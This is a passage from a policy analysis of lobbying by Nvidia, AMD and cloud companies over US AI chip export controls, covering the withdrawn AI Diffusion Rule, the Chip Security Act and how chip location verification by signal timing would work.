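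Their findings count against the claim that economic concentration reliably leads to political concentration, because small companies in concentrated sectors kept lobbying. Economic Liberties, a group that campaigns for stronger antitrust enforcement, reached a more alarming conclusion from case studies of particular industries, in which lobbying generally increased three to four years after concentration did. But a handful of industries is weak evidence about the whole economy, and one of them, oil, has many other reasons to lobby.

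### Lobbying alone

*Competition and political organization* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2012) found that, when lobbying over trade policy, firms in competitive industries tend to lobby together through a trade association, while firms in concentrated industries with distinctive products more often lobby individually. This seems to be the opposite of what Olson's argument suggests, which is that an industry with many competitors should struggle to organise.

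The study used lobbying reports from 1999 to 2001, which list the issues each client paid lobbyists to work on, to calculate how much of each industry's spending on trade lobbying came from individual firms rather than trade associations. Most industries relied heavily on one or the other. In roughly half of them, individual firms did more than 90% of the lobbying.

Bombardini and Trebbi explain the pattern by how much a firm gains from a favour that applies only to its own product. A steelmaker that wins a tariff on one grade of steel gains little if buyers can switch to a similar grade from another mill. It would rather have a tariff on all steel, so it lobbies through an association. When customers can't easily switch, a firm can raise its price behind a tariff on its own product and doesn't need one that also helps its competitors.

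Customers can't easily swap AI chips, since developers write a great deal of software for one company's chips. The rules also allow many favours that apply to a single firm. An export licence names one seller, so permission for Nvidia to ship its H20 to China doesn't let AMD sell its MI308 there. Other firms can't free-ride on Nvidia's lobbying for a licence, so Nvidia would have the same reason to lobby if it had fifty competitors. Olson's free-rider problem returns when firms want a general change, such as a higher performance threshold or the repeal of a country cap.

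It isn't clear that an industry gains influence when its firms lobby separately rather than through a trade association. In an earlier version of their work, Bombardini and Trebbi found that industries that lobbied mainly through associations got more tariff protection than those whose firms lobbied separately, though they could not say why. Mergers don't seem to make associations redundant either, since in Cowgill and colleagues' data, spending by an industry's trade associations rose after mergers too. A concentrated industry may use both channels, with each firm pursuing its own licences while the association argues for looser rules in general.

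### Can political power and market power feed each other?

Political favours can also change the number of firms in an industry, by helping a leading company pull further ahead of its rivals. This depends on the favours bringing market power, and there is some evidence that they do. *Market Power and Political Connections* (Fan and Zhou, 2023) uses a congressional procedure that changes how much influence committee members have. It estimates that 10% more connections with important members raised a company's markup, the gap between its prices and its costs, by 0.58 percentage points. The connected firms seemed to benefit from weaker competition for government contracts, which is a different kind of favour from an export licence.

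*Market Competition and Political Influence* (Callander, Foarta and Sugaya, 2022) models two firms that compete year after year and can each invest in better technology. A self-interested policymaker can shut the lagging firm out of the market by setting a minimum technical standard that only the leader can meet. In return, the leader pays the policymaker a share of the extra profit. In the model, even a small technical lead can therefore win a firm protection that helps it extend that lead.

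But the loop has a limit, because a firm that is far enough ahead can beat its rival without help and has little reason to keep paying for protection. The policymaker foresees this and withdraws protection before the leader gets that far, so that the follower can catch up and the leader will need help again. The leader expects this and stops investing just short of the point where it would lose protection. Callander and colleagues find that the market can end up with a protected monopoly that has stopped improving its technology.

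A location-verification rule that only one designer's chips could meet would be a standard of this kind. The limit in the model may not apply to export controls. A protected monopolist needs its policymaker less as its technology improves, but a chip designer needs BIS more, because a faster chip is more likely to exceed the licensing threshold. Nvidia could be far ahead of AMD and still have to ask permission for every sale to China. Its technical lead increases both what it can gain from friendly officials and their bargaining power over it.

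### How well does this fit compute rules?

In the model of Cowgill and colleagues, firms want the government to protect them, whereas Nvidia and AMD mostly want it to lift restrictions. The model can still apply, because the zero point of R stands for the policy that officials prefer, which may be a restriction. Suppose officials want an export control that lowers demand for the firms' chips from 10 to 5. If the calculation is repeated with 5 in place of 10, two firms win back 4 of the 5 they lost, and lobbying has to cover a loss of 8. A merged firm wins back all 5 and has to cover 12.5, so fewer firms again get more of what they want.

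The argument that industries with fewer firms have more influence only works if a restriction hurts all the firms alike. Compute rules often affect firms differently. A threshold may cover one company's chip but not its competitor's, and American customers waiting for the same chips may welcome a limit on sales to China. In an earlier version of their paper, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2022) allowed for firms that lobby against each other and found that concentration could then either strengthen or weaken the push for regulation. When two firms on opposite sides merge, they stop spending money to lobby against each other. Chipmakers and cloud companies sometimes take opposite sides, so adding up their lobbying budgets would exaggerate their joint influence.

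The model also leaves out organised opponents. Chipmakers have several, including Feith and the backers of the AI OVERWATCH Act in Congress. A simple way to include them is to raise w, since officials are more reluctant to grant a concession when someone will punish them for it. If w goes from 1 to 2 in the original example, the favour two firms obtain falls from 8 to about 2.9. A merger then raises it only to about 3.3. With these numbers, the strength of the opposition matters much more than whether the industry has one firm or two.

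Studies of tariffs suggest that opponents also matter in practice. Other industries use around half of manufacturing output as inputs, so a tariff that helps steelmakers hurts carmakers, who can lobby against it. *Lobbying Competition Over Trade Policy* (Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga, 2012) found that a model with such counter-lobbying fitted data from more than 40 countries. Including counter-lobbying substantially changed the estimates of how much governments cared about public welfare. A researcher who looked only at the winning side's lobbying could therefore misjudge how easily officials give way.

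Most of the studies above measure spending, which is a poor guide to influence. A company might spend heavily because it is losing, or very little because nobody is fighting it. McCarty and Shahshahani suspect that lack of opposition explains why American agriculture spends less on lobbying than any other sector and has only about 55 organisations lobbying in a typical year, against an average of 427. Total spending can also hide changes in what firms lobby on. When Congress took up financial reform after the 2008 crisis, lobbying on banking and finance jumped, but the finance industry's overall budget hardly moved, because firms had switched their lobbyists from other issues. Nvidia's total lobbying spending would likewise show its effort in Washington, but not what officials would have done without it.

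Some of the money also pays for help that a regulator should want. Bombardini and Trebbi note that lobbying budgets go to lobbyists rather than politicians, and that lobbyists supply documents, draft legislation and expert testimony. If Nvidia pays an engineer to explain to BIS why a proposed threshold would catch ordinary gaming cards, its spending rises and the rule may well improve. But the engineer could also leave out inconvenient facts, and the lobbying records would be the same.

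Other forms of influence hardly appear in the records. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, people count as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the work they do for a client over three months, so a chief executive who speaks to the president twice in that time would fall far below the threshold.

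## Why was the AI Diffusion Rule withdrawn?

The lobbying over the AI Diffusion Rule is easier to follow than most, because chip and cloud companies made much of their case in blog posts and formal comments. The Biden administration announced the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Earlier controls had mainly restricted sales to China and other countries that the US government distrusted. The new rule would have required a licence, or a licence exemption, to send an advanced AI chip to any country. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

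### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, in a favoured group. Companies based there could generally get the most advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. China and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed under a presumption of denial. All other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Israel, fell into a middle group and each faced a cap.

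BIS set the cap in units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 1,980 × 8, or roughly 15,800. Each middle-group country could receive 790 million units in total from 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s.

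With a chip 2.3 times as fast, the same allowance would cover only about 22,000. A country could get its cap raised by up to 100% if its government promised to protect the chips to American standards. Each buyer could import chips totalling 26.9 million units a year without a licence, which is about 1,700 H100s, worth $58 million at their release price. BIS planned to count only licensed chips towards the cap, so these imports would not have counted.

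A cloud company planning a large data centre in India would soon have run into a limit of 50,000 chips for the whole country. The rule therefore offered a special authorisation to companies based in the favoured group. Once BIS had approved such a company, it could build in any favoured or middle-group country, within three limits:

- no more than 25% of its AI computing power could be outside the favoured group
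- no more than 7% could be in any single country outside that group
- an American company had to keep at least half in the United States.

A company without this authorisation could apply to become an approved operator in one country at a time. Its limit in each country would have risen from the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these numbers to keep clusters under these limits about a year behind the size it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models.

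The rule also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced unpublished AI models. The companies' public objections were mostly about chips.

### Placing a million chips

Suppose an American cloud company has the special authorisation and owns computing power equal to a million H100s. It must keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It can put up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them, so it might place 70,000 each in India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates and 40,000 in Poland. The remaining 250,000 could go to partner countries such as Germany and Japan. To add 1,000 more in India, the company would have to buy about 14,300, including those 1,000, and install most of the rest in the United States.

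Those 70,000 chips in India are more than the country's whole cap, but they would not count towards it, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains. Three companies of this size could together have put 210,000 there. The real numbers might have been even higher. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the 7% limit would probably amount to hundreds of thousands of chips.

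A smaller company with the same authorisation would have had much less room.

| Limit | Company with 1,000,000 H100s | Company with 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum in the United States | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Maximum in all middle-group countries | 250,000 | 5,000 |
| Maximum in any one of them | 70,000 | 1,400 |

The smaller company's 1,400 chips are fewer than the 1,700 that any buyer could import each year without a licence, so the authorisation would have been almost useless to it. It could have applied for ordinary licences, but it would have competed with every other buyer for India's allocation of 50,000 chips. Approval as an operator in India would have allowed it far more chips, but only after the American and Indian governments had reached an agreement. It would have needed a similar agreement for each additional country, whereas a large cloud company needed only one approval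 for the whole world.

Either kind of approval also came with fixed costs. *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, required data centres to meet the standards the US government sets for its own most sensitive unclassified data and to pass an outside audit every year. Server areas could have no windows, and data centres needed either a guard patrol day and night or alarms that brought a response within 15 minutes. Operators had to account for the chips at each facility twice a year. Oracle had already been through the federal approval process for such data, but a firm renting out a few thousand chips probably had not.

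This is close to the kind of barrier to new rivals that Stigler thought industries wanted from the state. Amazon, Microsoft and Google stood to gain from it, but that alone doesn't show that they had captured BIS in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The rule also limited where those companies could build, and at least two of the large cloud companies campaigned against it. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, wrote "we don't need a ride" in response to the rule's supporters in government, who he said claimed to be protecting large American cloud companies from global competition.

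### The case for the rule

BIS argued that training the most advanced models takes very large clusters of chips, so the government could influence who develops such models by controlling where companies build the clusters. It worried that China would obtain the chips or the models through third countries, and cited public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. With a worldwide licence requirement, officials would at least know where the chips were going.

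*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out that companies tend to build data centres where power is cheap, obstacles are few and governments offer money. Some of those places are not reliably aligned with the United States and are hard to shield from Beijing. Each company may make a sensible choice, yet together they could build much of the world's AI capacity in places Washington would regret.

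The Biden White House wanted to avoid sending this technology offshore while making sure "the world's AI runs on American rails", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden's new AI restrictions as 'misguided'*. The special authorisation served both aims. On this view, favouring large American cloud companies was part of the policy, because BIS could inspect and punish them if they broke the conditions.

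Later evidence supports the worry about smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 is more than 13 times the cap for a middle-group country. The rule might not have stopped the smugglers, who were already breaking the law. But a sudden surge in orders from a small country would have been harder to overlook if each large order had needed a licence and counted towards a published total.

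### What the companies wanted

Nvidia attacked the whole rule. In a January 2025 blog post, Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret" that would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Finkle praised the first Trump administration and looked forward to "a return to policies that strengthen American leadership". Trump was to take office again a week later, so he was probably the statement's main audience.

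Some of Finkle's objections were weak. He complained that the rule would control technology already found in gaming PCs, but BIS had an exemption for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, and had extended it to nearly every country outside the embargoed group. The drafting was also less secret than he suggested. Oracle had criticised a draft on 19 December in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024), and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said that it and four other trade associations had written to the administration that month (CCIA, 2025).

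By 5 January, eight days before the rule was announced, Glueck's *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) described its favoured countries, special authorisation and exemption for small orders in detail. Glueck argued that cloud companies use most AI chips for ordinary services such as fraud detection and search, which threaten nobody. He wanted BIS to regulate only the few data centres big enough to train the most advanced models, since their power use would make them impossible to hide. This is a serious alternative because it would have covered the activity that most worried BIS with far less paperwork.

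Glueck was less convincing on the size of the threat and the cost of the rule. He called fears of diversion unfounded, arguing that companies tightly control the supply of chips. That is hard to reconcile with the smuggling estimates, although those don't show that chips leaked from American cloud companies' own data centres. He also wrote that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80%, but gave no calculation. By Epoch AI's estimate, Oracle and four other American companies already owned most of the world's AI computing capacity. The rule would have let them keep buying unlimited chips for use in the United States.

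In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published in February 2025, Microsoft made a narrower request, urging the new government to drop the caps but keep the security standards for data centres. Microsoft, which had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland, complained that the middle group included friends such as Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel. It warned that customers there would turn to China if they couldn't count on American supply. It also said more than half of the $80 billion it was spending on AI data centres that year would go to sites in the United States, which suggests that the requirement to keep half its capacity there would not have troubled it much.

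Microsoft's version of the rule would have removed the limits on its own growth and kept the requirements that its smaller competitors would have found hardest to meet. A company seeking a barrier to entry might propose this, but so might one that sincerely thought that security standards prevent smuggling and caps only annoy allies. Microsoft also asked for more resources for the Commerce Department, which would have sped up its own approvals and strengthened enforcement against all companies, including Microsoft.

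The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chipmakers' main trade body, which represents both Nvidia and AMD, objected to both the rule's content and how BIS had made it. Its president, John Neuffer, complained in January that the government had acted "without any meaningful input from industry", as Mobile World Live's *SIA chief slates latest US AI chip curbs* reported. That April, the association's formal submission, *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025), called the rule "poorly calibrated" and "uninformed by accurate data".

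The complaint about consultation was partly fair. BIS described a year of discussion with the Defense, Energy and State departments and the intelligence agencies, but invited public comments only after issuing the rule. Keeping companies out of the early drafting reduces the risk of information capture, but it also makes mistakes about markets and technology more likely and gives companies a good argument for scrapping the rule.

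Lobbying may well have persuaded BIS to give companies more time to comply. On 5 January, Glueck protested that they would get only 60 days. The published rule gave them about 120, which BIS justified by saying that companies needed time to study the rule and comment. The extra two months moved the deadline from March to May, which gave the new administration time to act before any company had to comply.

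### An announcement without a repeal

In its announcement of 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These were the companies' main arguments, and Microsoft had made the last one in almost the same terms.

Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes the department as having "initiated" a rescission, but the announcement did not repeal the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised to publish a formal notice and a replacement later. On the same day, BIS issued guidance on preventing chip diversion and a warning about China's own advanced chips.

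More than a year later, BIS had not formally removed the rule. The version of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked on 26 August 2026 still contained the 25%, 7% and 50% limits. The licence application instructions on the same site also included the method for calculating computing power for countries with a cap. Companies were relying on BIS's promise not to enforce the rule, and BIS could withdraw that promise far more easily than it could write a new rule.

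The government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda stated that BIS intended to rescind "portions" of the rule and issue a "more streamlined framework", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). This suggests that the government never meant to rescind the whole rule. In July 2025, President Trump's order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* created a programme to help companies sell complete packages of American AI technology abroad, but the programme does not replace the rule's controls.

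A replacement came close to publication on 26 February 2026, when BIS sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House budget office, which reviews major rules before agencies issue them. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that officials had drafted a rule requiring American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) reported that even close allies might have had to invest in American data centres before they could buy large quantities.

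The Commerce Department withdrew that draft on 13 March 2026. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that the budget office's website recorded the withdrawal without giving a reason. An official told Freifeld that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". By then, the administration had gone ten months without enforcing the old rule or issuing a new one.

### Did the companies bring the rule down?

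BIS wanted the rule to keep the largest clusters in places where China could not easily access them, and to make chip diversion harder. The rule would have failed if companies had built such clusters in risky countries without safeguards, or if smugglers had kept moving chips through the middle group of countries.

Policy clearly shifted towards the bound firms in May 2025. Nvidia and AMD could sell to the middle group without caps, and cloud companies could build there without the 7% limit. It is less clear whether policy also moved away from the public interest. BIS had cited American technological leadership as one of the rule's purposes, and Commerce now said the rule would damage that leadership. If customers in India or the Gulf would have turned to Huawei, a looser rule might have served that purpose better. This argument is weakest on supply, since Huawei would have needed many spare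 chips to serve those customers.

Most of the companies opposed the rule months before it was withdrawn, but evidence that they changed anyone's mind is missing. The best available comparison is between the two administrations. Oracle and the trade associations made much the same case to Biden's officials in December and January, and those officials published the rule anyway. Trump's officials heard it again and dropped the rule. The companies and their arguments had barely changed, so the different outcome was probably due mostly to the change in officials.

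The Trump administration had its own reasons to withdraw the rule. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's main executive order on AI and did so on his first day back in office. His administration favoured deregulation and had little attachment to a rule that the Biden administration had issued a week before leaving office. It had also blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China only a month before it dropped the rule, so it was not simply doing whatever Nvidia asked.

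Foreign governments also had grounds to object. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group, so the rule treated Germany and Poland differently within a single market. The European Commission expressed concern on the day of the announcement, and Microsoft wrote that Poland's leaders were asking why Washington had relegated them. These objections probably made it easier to withdraw the rule, but the administration can't have cared much about sparing allies if it was considering a tougher requirement for them less than a year later.

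Trump's dealings with Gulf states may explain the timing more specifically. He arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day BIS announced the rescission, and within days his administration and the United Arab Emirates had announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A campus that size could run more than a million advanced chips, but the rule capped the Emirates at 50,000 H100s, or 100,000 with assurances. The special authorisation and the approvals for single countries would have allowed more, but hardly enough. Nvidia's interest is difficult to separate from the president's diplomacy, because Nvidia would supply many of the chips and Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, joined the president in Riyadh.

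Finally, the rule had flaws that might well have led a new administration to rewrite it even without lobbying. BIS had to guess three years ahead how much computing power would be dangerous, even though chips improve every year. The rule also offended friendly governments and would have required a small agency to process applications from most of the world. But these flaws explain a revision better than a complete halt, because BIS could have raised the caps or moved Poland into the favoured group and left the rest in force, as Microsoft had asked.

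So lobbying probably did not decide the rule's fate, though it may have affected how and when the administration acted. The companies may have won the extra 60 days that gave the new administration more time to act before the compliance deadline, and they supplied a list of reasons for dropping the rule. That falls short of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. Internal drafts from early 2025 could change this assessment, particularly if they showed that BIS officials dropped plans to keep the security standards or the licence requirement after a company intervened.

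The February 2026 draft is some evidence against capture, because a captured agency would be unlikely to propose that Nvidia seek permission for nearly every foreign sale. Its withdrawal 15 days later could be evidence for capture. Companies may have blocked it, allies may have protested, or officials may have disagreed among themselves about tying chip sales to investment.

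## How did Nvidia and its trade association respond to chip-location bills?

Eight U.S. House members, four from each party, introduced the Chip Security Act two days after the Commerce Department announced it was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would make companies show that exported chips had stayed where they were supposed to go, instead of capping what each country could buy.

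That same month, Jensen Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) later opposed the bill.

### What the bill would require

The House Select Committee on the CCP, which deals with competition with China, posted the bill's original text. The bill covers two export-control classes of chip, 3A090 and 3A001.z, and computers built with them. Class 3A090, the main one for AI chips, starts at 4,800 units of total processing performance, the measure BIS used for its country caps. An H100 scores more than three times that, and a few of Nvidia's fastest gaming cards also pass the threshold.

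The original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Exporters would also have to report any sign that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. A second stage would look at whether to require further security features.

The *Chip Security Act* (2025), as released by the office of its lead sponsor, Rep. Huizenga, allowed a "chip security mechanism" to be software, firmware (the low-level code built into a device), hardware or physical security. A July 2025 draft filed with the House Rules Committee spelled out some easier ways to comply, listing periodic on-site audits and periodic certifications by companies with American headquarters. Another draft filed with the committee, dated 29 August 2025, extended the deadline from 180 days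 to a year.

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version that kept the one-year deadline but required mechanisms only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible on the day the bill became law. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) counted about four options in this version and noted that any one would be enough, with the Commerce Department choosing which. Later in 2026, Huizenga offered an amendment to the House defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, under which the department would first assess which mechanisms could work, consulting other departments and the public.

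Some of the options would be much harder to cheat than others. An inspector can count chips and check serial numbers, but Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or made at short notice. With enough warning, an operator who had resold chips could borrow others for the inspection. Certification is cheaper, but an American cloud company could end up vouching for its own data centres. Sending a signal to the chip depends least on trusting the operator.

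Rehman assumes that pressure from the SIA lengthened the deadlines. Private lobbying in the summer of 2025 could have done so, but the association's best-known statement against the bill can't have, because it dates from March 2026, seven months after the one-year deadline appeared. The drafters may also have realised that six months was too short. A new chip takes years to design, so a company could have met the original deadline only by adding software or firmware to existing chips.

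### Locating a chip by timing its reply

A signal-based check works by sending a message to the chip from a server in a known place and timing the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

Suppose a company says that its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore gets a reply from one of them in 10 milliseconds. The chip could be in Johor, Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but not in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Even if the owner found a way to send the signal at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the chip could be no more than 1,500 km from Singapore.

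A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because indirect cable routes and network congestion add delay. A chip in Johor might take 25 milliseconds to reply, long enough that it could also be in southern China. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so the tester can send many signals and use the fastest reply. Testing from servers in several cities narrows the area further.

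The method works less well close to China. Hanoi is about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out that a chip is in China only if the chip's reply arrived within about 1.3 milliseconds. That probably requires a server in or next to the data centre.

The tester also has to know that the right chip answered. Each chip can sign its replies with a secret key stored inside it. Someone who moved the chip to Shenzhen could leave a computer in Johor to relay messages, but the extra distance would delay the replies. To fool the test, the smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in a device near the server, so the check depends on how well the chip's designer protects the key.

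A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, leaving the missing signal as the only clue. But chips also go offline when they break or when operators switch them off for maintenance. If 1% of a fleet of 100,000 chips were offline on a given day, the exporter or BIS would have to account for 1,000 chips, and somebody might have to inspect them in person. Inspectors could use the signals to decide where to go, but they would still be needed. The signals also wouldn't reveal a Chinese company renting the chips remotely.

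### Security, kill switches and foreign trust

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues against the bill on security grounds. Companies sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries as elsewhere, so an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism might locate chips in military systems or critical infrastructure, or even use the mechanism to disable them. Because Nvidia supplies so much of the world's AI computing power, one flaw could affect a large part of it at once.

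How serious this objection is depends on the design. Audits and certifications add nothing to the chip. A signal-based check requires the chip to sign a short message but not to accept commands that change how it works. Allowing a choice of methods therefore makes the objection easier to meet, though it also makes the bill easier to evade. The March 2026 version covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so a designer could leave the software off chips in American military systems. But any added code can contain mistakes, and a secure site that keeps its computers off outside networks couldn't answer signals.

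The fear of a "kill switch", a way to turn off a chip remotely, comes partly from the bill itself. Section 4(b) of the Senate version required the Commerce and Defense departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally obtained chips, though it didn't require anyone to build such a feature. But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. That is fairly close to a kill switch, so critics have some reason to think that location checks would be only a first step.

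David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in an August 2025 blog post that the company's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should never have them. He compared such controls to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to decrypt messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. The comparison is a strong argument against a remote off switch but a weaker one against a location check, which doesn't give the government access to anyone's data.

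Nvidia had a pressing reason to publish that post. On 31 July 2025, just after Nvidia had regained permission to sell the H20 in China, the country's internet regulator summoned the company to answer questions about possible backdoors in the chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. A bill that had not passed either chamber was already causing Nvidia trouble with foreign customers. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so the security complaint may have been partly a pretext, but it could still reduce Nvidia's sales.

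Customers elsewhere might also dislike having their data centres report to Washington. The bill's supporters answer that verification could lead to more exports. According to the original text, it could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. This makes sense, because a government that can check where chips are has less need to cap how many are exported. But nothing in the quoted passage obliges BIS to loosen controls in return, so a company would be accepting a definite duty in the hope of easier licences later.

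Nvidia also questioned whether chip sales were dangerous enough to justify such controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes the company comparing the threat from commercial chip sales to that from jetliners and pickup trucks. The fund replies that Nvidia chips have turned up in Chinese military systems, and that President Trump told officials in his AI plan to explore location verification. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, confirmed that they were doing so.

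Huang's position on smuggling eventually changed. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Both claims can be true, since smugglers can buy from an honest seller, but they leave open how much the seller should do to find out where its chips go.

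### Could Nvidia have complied all along?

Supporters said from the start that the technology was ready. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, told Reuters in 2025 that it "already exists". Nvidia did not publicly confirm this. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

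Foster gave a different account in an interview with MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises. He said that Nvidia representatives who worked with him on the technical questions had told him the company could implement the measures, though they never put it in writing. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

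Foster is a sponsor of the bill and benefits from the story. But he was a physicist before he entered Congress and has designed chips, so he is less likely than most legislators to have misunderstood an engineer. His account is also technically plausible. Since the H100, each Nvidia data-centre chip has carried a unique secret key, which customers can use to check that the chip is genuine. A chip could use the same kind of key to sign a timed reply to a location check. Running such a system reliably for hundreds of thousands of chips in dozens of countries would be harder, and an engineer who said "we can do this" may not have meant that it could be done within six months.

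The SIA's statement and Foster's could both be true, since the association also represents companies that may lack Nvidia's software or staff, and "potentially infeasible" is a cautious claim. The SIA's statement is harder to defend as a description of the March 2026 version, which would have accepted inspections. Companies and BIS officials already visit buyers of controlled goods, so inspections are an established practice.

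If Foster is right, Nvidia benefited from doubts about feasibility that its own engineers did not share. That resembles information capture, since most legislators can't judge feasibility themselves. The case would be much stronger if we knew when the conversations with Foster took place and whether Nvidia saw or approved the association's statement. If its engineers didn't know the answer until after March 2026, nobody withheld anything. In any case, the claim didn't persuade Foster, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill despite the association's objections.

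Meanwhile, Nvidia was building software that could do part of what the bills would require. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres. The tool could also indicate which country the chips were in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

An optional tool would do little, because a smuggler wouldn't install it. But *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (specialist AI cloud companies) outside the United States, and that it could track processors for US government audits. If a neocloud bought 10,000 chips and only 7,000 appeared in the software, Nvidia would have reason to ask about the other 3,000. However, the requirement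 as Faisal describes it applies to neoclouds, and the servers in the Super Micro case allegedly reached China through a chain of other companies.

The announcement also weakens the argument about foreign trust, since Nvidia evidently expects these customers to accept some tracking. Customers may still object less to software they install themselves than to a mechanism required in the chip by American law. The timing may also help Nvidia. Faisal describes the current bill as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the Commerce Department decided that software like Fleet Intelligence was enough, Nvidia would already have a compliant product, while AMD might have to build or adapt one.

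### Into the defence bill

Congress passes a defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, every year, so legislators often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. In July 2026, Senate leaders included the Chip Security Act in a package of changes to the fiscal 2027 bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted by the office of Sen. Jim Banks, a Republican who backed the measures, reported significant opposition from the tech industry to all three and said the administration had not publicly taken a position.

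By then, Senate Democrats had voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

In November, news outlets reported that Huang had had a relationship with a woman suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that this made the chip measures more likely to pass (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). Opponents continued to argue against the measures, and on 17 November the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt called for a "clean" defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

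House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. He agreed on the need to combat smuggling and have strong licensing rules, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The chairmen of the two committees involved accused him of "willful blindness" on national security and urged Congress to pass export-control legislation before the end of the year.

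Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three measures on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, called this his first signal of support. According to Faisal, the measures needed only Scott's approval to join the defence package, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text but were likely to do so within days. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and President Trump had to sign it.

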